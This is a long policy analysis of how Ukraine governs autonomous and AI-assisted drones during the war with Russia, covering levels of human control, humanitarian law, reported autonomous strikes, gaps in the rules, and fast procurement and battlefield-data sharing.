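# Governing military AI during a war that rewards rapid autonomy

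## Why war pushes a state towards autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A sea mine comes close to this definition, since it explodes under whichever ship sets it off. Small cameras and cheap processors have now made such autonomy possible on ordinary battlefield drones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has given both armies strong reasons to use autonomy. Radio jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, trained soldiers are scarce, and each side counters the other's equipment within weeks or months.

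Governing autonomous weapons means deciding which tasks a machine may do alone, checking that it does them well enough, and keeping a person accountable for the result. A state fighting for its survival can gain, at least for a while, by doing less of this work.

### The tasks inside a drone attack

A drone attack consists of several tasks, and software can take them over one at a time. Navigation brings the drone to the right area. Software can compare the camera's view with stored maps where jamming blocks satellite positioning. Target recognition detects and classifies objects, such as vehicles, in camera images. Terminal guidance steers the drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has already chosen. Target selection is the choice of what to attack. A weapon becomes autonomous in the strict sense only when software makes that choice and nobody has to confirm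 it.

A drone can therefore do a good deal by itself without being an autonomous weapon system. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route on its own, but an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand. Kateryna Bondar describes the drone in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

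With a human in the loop, an attack happens only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This still counts as an autonomous weapon system because it can attack without any action by the person. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person accepts the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Someone supervising the system can do little without a working radio link to it.

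With terminal guidance, the person's role can change quickly during a single flight. The pilot finds a target and locks the software onto it, and the software then flies the drone. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, but nobody can call the drone back if jamming cuts it. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human in the loop, with operators able to override the software, but it also describes drones that lock on from outside a jammed area and continue with no human in the loop. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different moments in the same attack.

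Some military AI is targeting software, which gathers, ranks or recommends targets for people to decide on but doesn't steer weapons. Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield information system, is partly this kind of software. It combines drone video, satellite images, sound recordings and written reports into a shared digital map that commanders can open on a phone or tablet.

### What the law asks of the people who attack

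International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no separate rules for autonomous weapons, so its general duties apply to them as they do to artillery. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. As precautions, they must verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. They must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to check the legality of any new weapon before using it, which lawyers call a weapons review.

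These duties fall on people and states, who do not meet them merely by using software that recognises objects. According to CSIS, the software in ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on module for drones, can identify tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Even a correct label does not settle whether an attack is lawful, because the minivan may carry ammunition or a family, and the infantryman may be surrendering. The duty to cancel an attack is even harder to meet once a drone has locked on to a target and lost its link to its operator.

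### How jamming and scarce soldiers reward autonomy

The typical weapon of this war is the FPV drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers using video from its camera, often straight into the target. It needs a radio link to carry the video to the pilot and commands back. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio and satellite signals, attacks that link. Small jammers protect the space close to a valuable vehicle, so the video tends to fail in the last moments of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged to Bondar that even friendly jamming brings drones down.

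Drone makers first responded to jamming by changing radio frequencies, and the other side adjusted its jammers to match. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, engineers then gave FPV drones terminal guidance, which lets them fly the last stretch without a link, or a spool of optical fibre, which carries a signal that jammers can't block. The study, written for the Australian Army's research centre, covers events up to June 2026 and is based on 38 interviews with Ukrainian fighters and developers and with Australian officials and specialists.

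A fibre-optic cable keeps a pilot in control of a drone until impact despite jamming, so jamming alone does not force a state to hand decisions to software. But each drone still takes up one skilled pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine is short of skilled pilots.

Ukraine's army is severely short of people. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*, cites a CSIS estimate that 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainians were killed, wounded or missing between February 2022 and June 2026. Ukrainian officers told Bondar that their central aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat entirely, which Bondar calls an "existential necessity" for an army that Russia outnumbers. Flying an FPV drone by hand requires constant fine control, sometimes with a video delay of two or three seconds, whereas soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.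 Another motive is to protect pilots, whom Russian units hunt. Pilots can work from farther away when the software needs less input from them.

A state can replace soldiers with machines while people still make the decisions. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) compares that October 2026 total with 7,511 missions in January. The missions include supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, where using drones keeps people off the road. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground and aerial drones, all remotely controlled by people.

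The speed of adaptation connects these pressures. Molloy measures the innovation cycle in weeks, while Ukraine's military describes changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Jamming satellite signals gives an advantage to drones with onboard navigation, and jamming around the target gives an advantage to those with terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, terminal guidance has nothing to lock onto, and the next useful step is software that searches for targets and picks one. Each step looks modest to the engineers who take it and solves a problem that is killing soldiers that month, but the last one moves from assisting the pilot to replacing the pilot's decision.

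ZIR's makers told Bondar that they were working towards a drone that flies, finds a target and attacks it on its own. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, described a five-step plan that begins with terminal guidance and leads to flights in which the pilot only launches the drone and marks a point on the map.

Technical limits have held back this last step more than the law has. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. They generally agreed that navigation, recognition and guidance worked separately, but that nobody had combined them into a reliable weapon that could search, decide and attack alone. One developer with Ukraine's National Guard disagreed in part, saying that both sides already had the capability but rarely used it, and expected wider adoption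 within 18 months. An officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces reported that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN likewise judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Opponents also adapt to the software. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation, in which drones struck Russian air bases, Russian crews changed the appearance of parked aircraft to confuse image recognition. Developers respond by retraining their models on new footage, so the version that flies next month may differ from the one tested.

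### What a higher hit rate is worth

The best-known figures on the gains from autonomy come from Bondar's study, for which she interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They estimated that autonomous navigation (which here includes terminal guidance) raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units could then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

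These figures are practitioners' estimates from early 2025, not results from a controlled trial, and some of the practitioners sell the equipment. The estimates are reasonably consistent with each other. Eight or nine drones per target implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 per cent, which matches the 10 to 15 per cent that front-line operators reported for most FPV missions. CSIS also summarises the gain as "three to four times", but that fits only the top of the earlier range. A rise from 10 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent is a seven- or eightfold gain.

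If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones on average for each hit and pays *c*/*p*. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100. For illustration, the table assumes a $500 drone and a $100 module.

| Method | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
| Pilot steers to impact | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
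| Software steers the last stretch | 70% | 1.4 | about $860 |
| Software steers the last stretch | 80% | 1.25 | $750 |

On these assumptions the module cuts the cost of a hit by between about two thirds and 85 per cent. Even if it raises the hit rate only from 20 to 70 per cent, an army would save money with any module cheaper than $1,250, two and a half times the price of the drone. The gain is much smaller for the best pilots, so terminal guidance is worth most to an army that has to use inexperienced ones. Highly skilled operators told Bondar that they hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent a hit by manual control costs $1,000, not much more than a hit with the software.

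The hit rate omits much that matters for governance. A "hit" here means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The rate also includes hits on wrongly chosen targets. If a pilot locks onto a civilian truck by mistake, better guidance makes civilian deaths more likely.

AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them, about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built that year. The newer figures measure volume more than accuracy. According to Molloy, more than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, up from about 5,000 made by seven companies in 2022, and the armed forces used more than 200,000 a month on average. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified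 Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure measures image recognition, so it is not comparable with Bondar's hit rates.

### Russia's parallel efforts

If Ukraine limited its use of autonomous weapons, Russia would not be bound to do the same. Russian drones also use cameras to navigate and to home in on targets. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that a Russian operator still had to determine the target, but the drone could increasingly pursue it alone after that. She saw no automatic decision-making on either side. Russian research institutes, a university and subsidiaries of the state arms group Rostec work on military AI, though Russia has published less about it since 2022.

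Ukraine invents faster than Russia, and its Delta system holds an integrated store of battlefield data from which software can learn, while Russia was still trying to build an equivalent. Russia has more resources and centralised production, which it has used to produce technologies such as fibre-optic drones at scale once they work. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that Russia was also enlarging the structure of its own Unmanned Systems Forces in November 2026. This makes delay look dangerous to Ukrainian commanders. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, predicted that Ukraine had to win the race for autonomy by 2027.

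### The war and Ukraine's institutions in December 2026

The war shows no sign of an early end that would relieve this pressure. American mediators last brought Russia and Ukraine together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. The two sides agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). On 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that no further round was planned before the end of the year, although he thought it too early to call the process stalled. Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reported daily Russian attacks on Kyiv in the first week of December. Ukrainian forces were also attacking on two fronts.

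The people in charge of Ukraine's weapons changed during the same year. On 16 July, parliament backed a new government under Prime Minister Serhiy Koretsky (Sukhanych, *Ukraine’s Parliament Backs New 16-Member Government Under Prime Minister Koretsky*, 2026), and President Volodymyr Zelensky made Yevhen Khmara, from the security service SBU, acting defence minister. Parliament confirmed Khmara on 19 August with 312 votes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. He replaced Mykhailo Fedorov, a former digital minister who had strongly promoted AI. In May 2026 Fedorov was still praising an arrangement that lets foreign partners train their models on Ukrainian war data (The Insider, *General AI*, 2026).

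The Defence Ministry sets policy, runs Delta and carries out codification, which registers a product as a supply item so that the state can buy it. Miroshnychenko's *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded* (2026) explains that the General Staff usually names a particular drone from a particular maker, and the Defence Procurement Agency then signs the contract. Mykhailo Drapatyi has been commander-in-chief of the armed forces since July, when Zelensky dismissed Oleksandr Syrskyi amid large protests. The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch for drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reports that in December the military was also setting up a command for strikes deep inside Russia, which will leave that branch unchanged.

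Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, funds, tests and promotes new weapons. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, left in October 2026 before the cluster had named a successor, and its chief operating officer, Iryna Zabolotna, took charge of its development during the transition (Militarnyi, *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster*, 2026).

When Bondar did her research, Ukrainian law and policy defined neither "autonomy" nor "autonomous weapons system". Soldiers and manufacturers often used "autonomous" for any machine without a crew.

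## Deciding what a machine may do without a human

A ban on autonomous weapons would give little guidance to soldiers who call every uncrewed machine autonomous. Rules that a unit can follow must specify which functions software may take over, which targets it may attack, where it may attack them and how long it may search. Allowing software to navigate is an easy decision, because a drone harms nobody by finding its own way. It is harder to decide whether software may select targets, and the answer can depend on whether the drone is hunting other drones over a field or people in a town.

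### Targets, places and time

The case for delegation is strongest against incoming drones and missiles. A Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, has nobody aboard who could surrender, and defenders have little time to stop it. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, Danylo Tsvok, head of the Defence Ministry's Defence AI Center A1, says interceptor drones already use computer vision to lock onto Shaheds. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptors account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills and have success rates of up to 95 per cent when AI assists them. An interceptor can still chase a friendly aircraft or drop debris on a street, but a Shahed that gets through also kills people.

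Attacks on vehicles are harder to justify, and attacks on people harder still. A howitzer is a military object whatever its crew does. Software could spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight only if it recognised them through a moving camera. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* reports that in May 2026 aides to Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine's AI mostly identified equipment rather than soldiers. Targeting equipment can still kill soldiers and civilians, since tanks have crews and civilians drive trucks. The focus on equipment would also be easy to reverse. Developers train models on the ministry's library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos, which includes footage of people running and hiding as drones close in.

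Where a machine operates matters because the same mistake does more harm where civilians live. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, describes the front as a "kill zone" in which either army can kill anyone, on foot or in a vehicle. Soldiers still hold positions there, and ground drones still carry out the wounded, whom the law protects much as it protects civilians. Fedorov expects the zone to empty of people entirely, leaving machines to fight machines. If that happened, most of the objections to autonomous attack there would no longer apply.

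With a fixed target, people can do most of the legal work before launch. They can check what a building is for, look at its surroundings and choose an hour when few people are near. If the target moves, the software has to search for it, and the commander's checks go out of date during the search.

A fixed target offers much less protection in a town. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attacked the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had directed it to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

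The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times's investigation, lists their reasons: the drones in the attack had cameras and small computers but no antennas, and none of the group of about six sent radio signals. The newspaper's reporters saw two similar wrecks, but its article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. If the account is right, the drone killed them because it made an error in flying, not because it misidentified a target. A list of permitted targets would therefore not have saved them, but a ban on autonomous attacks in towns would have applied to this attack.

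Limits on time and area reduce the chances to make a mistake. A drone that flies at speed *v* and watches a strip of width *w* for a time *t* searches an area of *w* × *v* × *t*. If each square kilometre holds *d* civilian vehicles, and the software mistakes a fraction *e* of them for targets, the drone will find about *d* × *e* × *w* × *v* × *t* false targets per flight.

Suppose a drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and watches a strip 200 metres wide. There is one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres, and the software mistakes 5 per cent of these vehicles for targets. In ten minutes the drone searches two square kilometres and finds on average 0.05 false targets, or 0.3 in an hour. A thousand ten-minute searches would produce about 50. These inputs are invented, and real errors would also cluster, because smoke or an unfamiliar type of van can cause the same mistake in every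 drone that runs the same software.

### Which of Ukraine's rules bind

Accounts of Ukraine's rules contradict each other, in one case within a single article. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, describes a broader ban on the use of AI during the final stage of interception in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). None of these accounts names an order or gives its date.

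Mako's version cannot be literally correct, because the ministry buys terminal guidance, which is AI in the final stage. "Interception" usually means shooting something down, so it is an odd word for an attack on soldiers. The ministry may have written the rule for interceptor drones, in which case it might not cover ground attack.

The ministry probably requires human confirmation as working policy without having published any text that defines autonomous attack or sets conditions for it. This would make both halves of UNITED24 Media's account true. It also fits Tsvok's assurance, reported by Euromaidan Press, that the country is developing no fully autonomous weapons and leaves the last decision to people. Military officials were still giving the same assurance in October 2026, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* ("Ukraine tests drones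 with artificial intelligence"). A minister can abandon such statements of principle without repealing anything.

The armed forces have a doctrine on the subject, *Use of Unmanned Systems in the Defence Forces of Ukraine* (OP 3-0(46), dated 1 January 2024). It defines an unmanned system as equipment that can perform its tasks autonomously, by remote control or according to a pre-set plan. The definition treats autonomy as one ordinary way of operating and places no limit on it.

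The most detailed limits come from outside the state. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war among those who fight, wrote a booklet for Ukrainian forces, *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*. The Ukrainian edition, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), dates from December 2025. Geneva Call also supplies the definition that Bondar found missing, in terms close to the usual meaning of an autonomous weapon system. The booklet's main limits are these:

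- People must keep "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack.
- Forces must not use autonomous systems in densely populated areas, except in cases of "imperative military necessity".
- Forces should use them only where they know how many civilians are present, can watch the situation continuously and can intervene.
- A system that loses its link should return, shut down or disable itself.

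Ukrainian units would struggle to follow all of this, because a drone that turns back whenever jamming cuts its link loses the main advantage of autonomy. The booklet also contradicts itself, since read strictly it forbids the weapons whose use it regulates. A system that selects its own target after launch can leave that choice to a person only if human control includes decisions made beforehand about the area, the kind of target and the length of the search. Geneva Call's checklist seems to exclude that reading, because it requires the operator to retain the final decision on engagement.

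The booklet is not binding. Geneva Call recommends it "for study and application" and notes that the armed forces lack clear regulations on unmanned systems. The binding texts are older and more general.

| Text | Bearing on autonomy | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I | General duties in attack, whatever the weapon | Binds Ukraine and its forces |
| Criminal Code, Article 438 | Punishes war crimes, whatever the weapon | Binds individuals |
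| Defence Ministry Order No. 164 (2017) | Tells the armed forces how to implement humanitarian law | Binds the armed forces |
| Doctrine OP 3-0(46) (2024) | Definition of unmanned systems includes autonomous operation | Guides commanders |
| Ministry ban that the press reports | A person must verify the target | Unclear without a published text |
| Geneva Call's booklet (2025) | Human control, limits on place and civilian presence | Recommendation |

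A Ukrainian commander who sent an autonomous drone against a village market would commit a crime under existing law. Outsiders cannot tell whether sending one against an isolated trench would break a ministry rule.

### Strikes that test the rule

The best-known case comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, whose claim New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine around mid-2024. The drones flew in what he called "Terminator mode", with no link to a pilot and no video feed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises their task as destroying anything in a given area. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and one truck had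 been hit.

According to UNITED24 Media, Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for these deaths, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Nobody watched the attack. An inspection flight can show bodies and a damaged truck, but on heavily contested ground it may not show which weapon hit them. It is also unclear from the account what most of the ten drones did. Kokhanovskyy has an interest as a developer who wants Ukraine's rules to change and is building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

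Even so, the claim is technically plausible. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently, but a drone ordered to attack everything does not have to. That order is also the most troubling part of the story, because the legality of the attack then depended on the area containing only enemy soldiers who were still able to fight. The unit would have needed good evidence of that before launch.

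Retellings have made the claim sound more certain. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the event the first "confirmed" case of its kind. It is also unclear whether the test broke a rule, since the date of the ban is unknown and the strike may have come first.

Fedorov was a better-placed witness, but his account has less detail. Shortly after losing his post as defence minister in July 2026, he told Kramer that in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. As minister, Fedorov would have known about such tests, but he also mentioned an AI weapon under test in Ukraine as something to work on in the private sector. The interview gives no dates, targets or results. Meduza adds that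 no deaths were reported, which is weak reassurance about strikes in occupied territory.

Crimea may not have been the first case. In May 2025 Fedorov, then digital minister, announced the first combat use of a carrier drone that releases two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered mother drone sees first combat use, minister says* quotes his claim that its AI "independently identifies and selects targets", such as aircraft and air defences. If that was accurate, Ukraine was already using autonomous weapons in combat while CSIS was calling full autonomy an aspiration. He may instead have meant software that recognises a parked aircraft at an airfield chosen by people, though the machine would still make the final selection.

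At the Kyiv Security Forum in April 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, who heads President Zelensky's office and previously ran military intelligence, called for "autonomous systems that can identify targets and manoeuvre independently" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*). He reasoned that adding drones no longer solved the problem because both armies had nearly exhausted existing ways of controlling them. He added that Ukraine already had such systems.

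Budanov did not say who would approve an attack. A drone that identifies a tank and waits for a person's decision would satisfy the reported rule. Fedorov was more direct in June, while still minister. He predicted cheap drones that would "search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. Senior officials were advocating, or at least predicting, what the ministry's own AI centre said Ukraine was not building.

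The largest reported plan has the weakest evidence. The Atlantic described preparations, which stopped in July 2026, to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow's airports. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, reports that two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming, while a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed.

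### Does survival override the limit?

Fedorov has made the boldest argument for removing limits, telling Kramer that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them "will be protected". On this view, an outnumbered army that accepted limits would lose lives and possibly the war, without restraining Russia.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. This prediction may well be right, but it does not establish that states are entitled to act this way. Hoskins also regards the human in the loop as largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine.

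Humanitarian law is meant for states at war, including those fighting for survival. Its rules already account for military necessity, so a government cannot invoke necessity to escape them. As Geneva Call explains, necessity allows only measures indispensable to a legitimate military aim, and the principle of humanity still applies to those measures.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and civilian presence. Under this position, Ukraine could let software shoot down Shahed drones but not attack infantry. The survival argument is much weaker against these limits than against a total ban, because the state keeps the uses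 that most directly protect its cities.

Mako objects that when software selects the target, it becomes harder to establish who decided and on what basis. A drone flying without a communications link may leave no operator's log or video with which to investigate a strike. Without those records, even an army that obeys the law would struggle to disprove a false accusation. Mako also expects that the first state to make autonomous killing normal would push others to follow.

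Some of the replies rest on Ukraine's own interests. Geneva Call warns that violations could damage Ukraine's international standing, which would be a military problem for a country that depends on foreign weapons and money. *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі* ("Killer robots will fly in the sky"; Achkasova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers consider the risks of mass use too high for now, and that one asked who would be responsible if a child died.

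Much of the dispute depends on how much military value software adds by choosing targets, and there is little public evidence on this. The high hit rates that practitioners reported to CSIS came from software that steered drones, usually to targets people had already chosen. Ukraine can get most of that benefit under a rule that requires a person to choose the target. Letting software choose helps when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or when there are too few pilots for the available drones. Neither army has published how often this happens, or how often the software then chooses correctly. Ukraine loses little under the rule if such cases are rare, but it will lose a great deal if jamming soon makes them the norm, and its commanders will know this long before any outside critic does.

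Defenders of autonomy also argue that it can spare civilians, because software does not panic or take revenge, and a drone that homes in on its target is less likely to crash somewhere else when its link fails. The argument is convincing for interceptors, which protect the people below them. For ground attacks, autonomy should be compared with a tired pilot watching a failing picture, not with an ideal pilot. In Zaporizhzhia, a pilot might have steered around the building or broken off the attack, but only with working video. Settling the matter would require counting wrongful strikes per attack, with and without autonomous target selection, in similar places. No such count is public, so Fedorov's assurance that "the risks are not as high as you think" is only an opinion for now.

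### How a limit erodes

Broad exceptions can make a limit ineffective. Geneva Call would allow autonomous systems in densely populated areas in cases of imperative necessity, and gives defence against attacks as an example. This makes sense for shooting down missiles over a city, but a country under invasion can describe almost everything its army does as defence against attacks. The booklet's checklist has a broader exception. It bars a crew from launching until the crew has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Human control is one of those points, so a commander could authorise a launch without confirmation of it. The checklist does not specify how senior the commander must be or when the permission expires.

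Loose wording has a similar effect. In September 2026 the Defence Ministry and Brave1 tested modules that guide drones onto moving ground targets. The trial concerned terminal guidance, but Shpodareva (2026) reported it under a headline that describes autonomous weapons, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets themselves"). People who are used to such headlines may see nothing new when the decision to strike really is transferred to software.

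Some drones can also work either with a pilot or without one. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("It is no longer possible to stop development") describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, which comes from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat and is used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade. A rule that classifies products is of little use for such drones, so the limit has to apply to how a unit uses them on a given mission.

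The word "test" may create the most harmful loophole. Ukraine's official position, as Mako reports it, is that the country does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. A government could truthfully say this while carrying out repeated strikes with prototypes, because a prototype under test has not been fielded. But a test with a live weapon is an attack for anyone in the target area, and humanitarian law does not exempt trials. Advocates can also use successful tests to argue for lifting the limit, as Kokhanovskyy's campaign to change the rules shows.

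A ministry could close this gap by counting every live strike as use. It could then require a named commander to approve each strike in writing, with a defined area and time limit, and require a report on what the drone hit. Neither Kramer's account of the Crimea strikes nor Small Wars Journal's accounts of Bakhmut name anyone who gave such approval.

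## Buying weapons fast and sharing battlefield data

A defence ministry shapes autonomous weapons through its purchases as well as its rules. Companies build what it will pay for and can train their software only on footage they can get. In 2026, Ukraine's government made weapons easier to register, widened a programme that pays units for confirmed hits, and opened its combat footage to Ukrainian and foreign companies.

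### From a unit's request to a contract

The procurement path begins with a problem at the front, such as a Russian jammer that has started to bring down a brigade's drones. The Defence Ministry collects these problems from the forces and looks for products that might solve them.

A company with only a prototype can apply to Brave1 for a grant to pay for development before any unit has agreed to buy. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off*, an opinion article from August 2026, describes a cluster of more than 300 companies in which officials share data with founders and discuss with them what works. Valeriya Ionan, who wrote the article, is a former deputy digital minister, so this is a favorable account.

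In April 2026 the government added a stage between the prototype and the large contract. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a briefing by the law firm Asters, explains that under Cabinet Resolution No. 489 the ministry can buy a small quantity of a new product and give it to chosen units for use in combat. After a favourable report on the results, the product can move to codification and bigger orders. The maker's profit may not exceed 25 per cent of production cost, a cap that suits hardware better than software. A guidance module that costs $60 to produce could earn its maker at most $15. Training the model may account for much of the real expense, so the cap's effect depends heavily on whether the ministry counts training as a production cost.

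Codification has become much easier. *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a briefing by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko, reports that on 2 March 2026 the Cabinet dropped the requirement that the state confirm an urgent need for a product before codifying it. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, register them without the state customer's consent and bear full responsibility for the content, according to LB.ua (2026). dev.ua reports that the state now accepts the manufacturer's own quality certificate when buying drones and tactical electronic warfare equipment, without adding checks.

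The ministry codified 1,526 models in the first eight months of 2026, an average of more than six a day, against 983 in the same months of 2025, according to its statement *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). At this pace, codification can hardly establish whether target recognition software can distinguish a tank from a tractor, though it can record what the maker promises.

Equipment reaches soldiers by several routes. The Defence Procurement Agency signs the large central contracts. A resolution also lets commanders buy tactical drones and electronic warfare equipment without complicated approvals. The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones, electronic warfare equipment* dates it to a 24 December during Rustem Umerov's time as defence minister (2023 to 2025). UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front* adds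 that units can buy components such as motors and batteries without the full paperwork required for codified products. The points system is another route, and it supplies even uncodified FPV drones.

These routes affect which drones a purchasing rule on autonomy would cover. A rule requiring makers to declare at codification whether their software can select targets would miss uncodified drones. A condition on payment would cover more of them, because the state also pays for trial purchases and points orders, but it would still miss drones that volunteers donate.

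A change in November 2023 cut the time needed to admit new models to 20 days, according to the ministry's *Only five documents*. Admission therefore took longer before the invasion and for most of its first two years. Much of the rest of the process has no prewar equivalent. Brave1, for example, opened only in 2023. By Fedorov's count, in Censor.net's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to codification*, Ukraine had two makers of electronic warfare equipment when the invasion began and now has about 200. By the same count, the number of ground robot makers grew from zero to more than 100.

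Feedback from the front is also quick. Ionan writes that an engineer in Kyiv can receive data from a unit, find a fault, send out a correction and learn within days whether it works, while in most countries this takes months or years. The ministry could track these corrections through codification. CSIS reports that Ukraine has started to codify AI modules separately from the drones that carry them, so makers could register each new software version under the module's entry.

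### Points for confirmed hits

Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, combat units earn points for destroying targets and spend them on equipment. The programme's present form dates from August 2025. A unit uploads video and photographs of a strike to Delta, and Brave1 checks them and credits the points. An authorised member of the unit then orders drones, ground robots or electronic warfare equipment from Brave1 Market, an online catalogue. The Defence Procurement Agency contracts with the manufacturer, which delivers directly to the unit. Equipment arrives an average of 10 days after it is ordered, according to the ministry's guide *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* reports that units may order uncodified FPV drones only from manufacturers that the agency has vetted.

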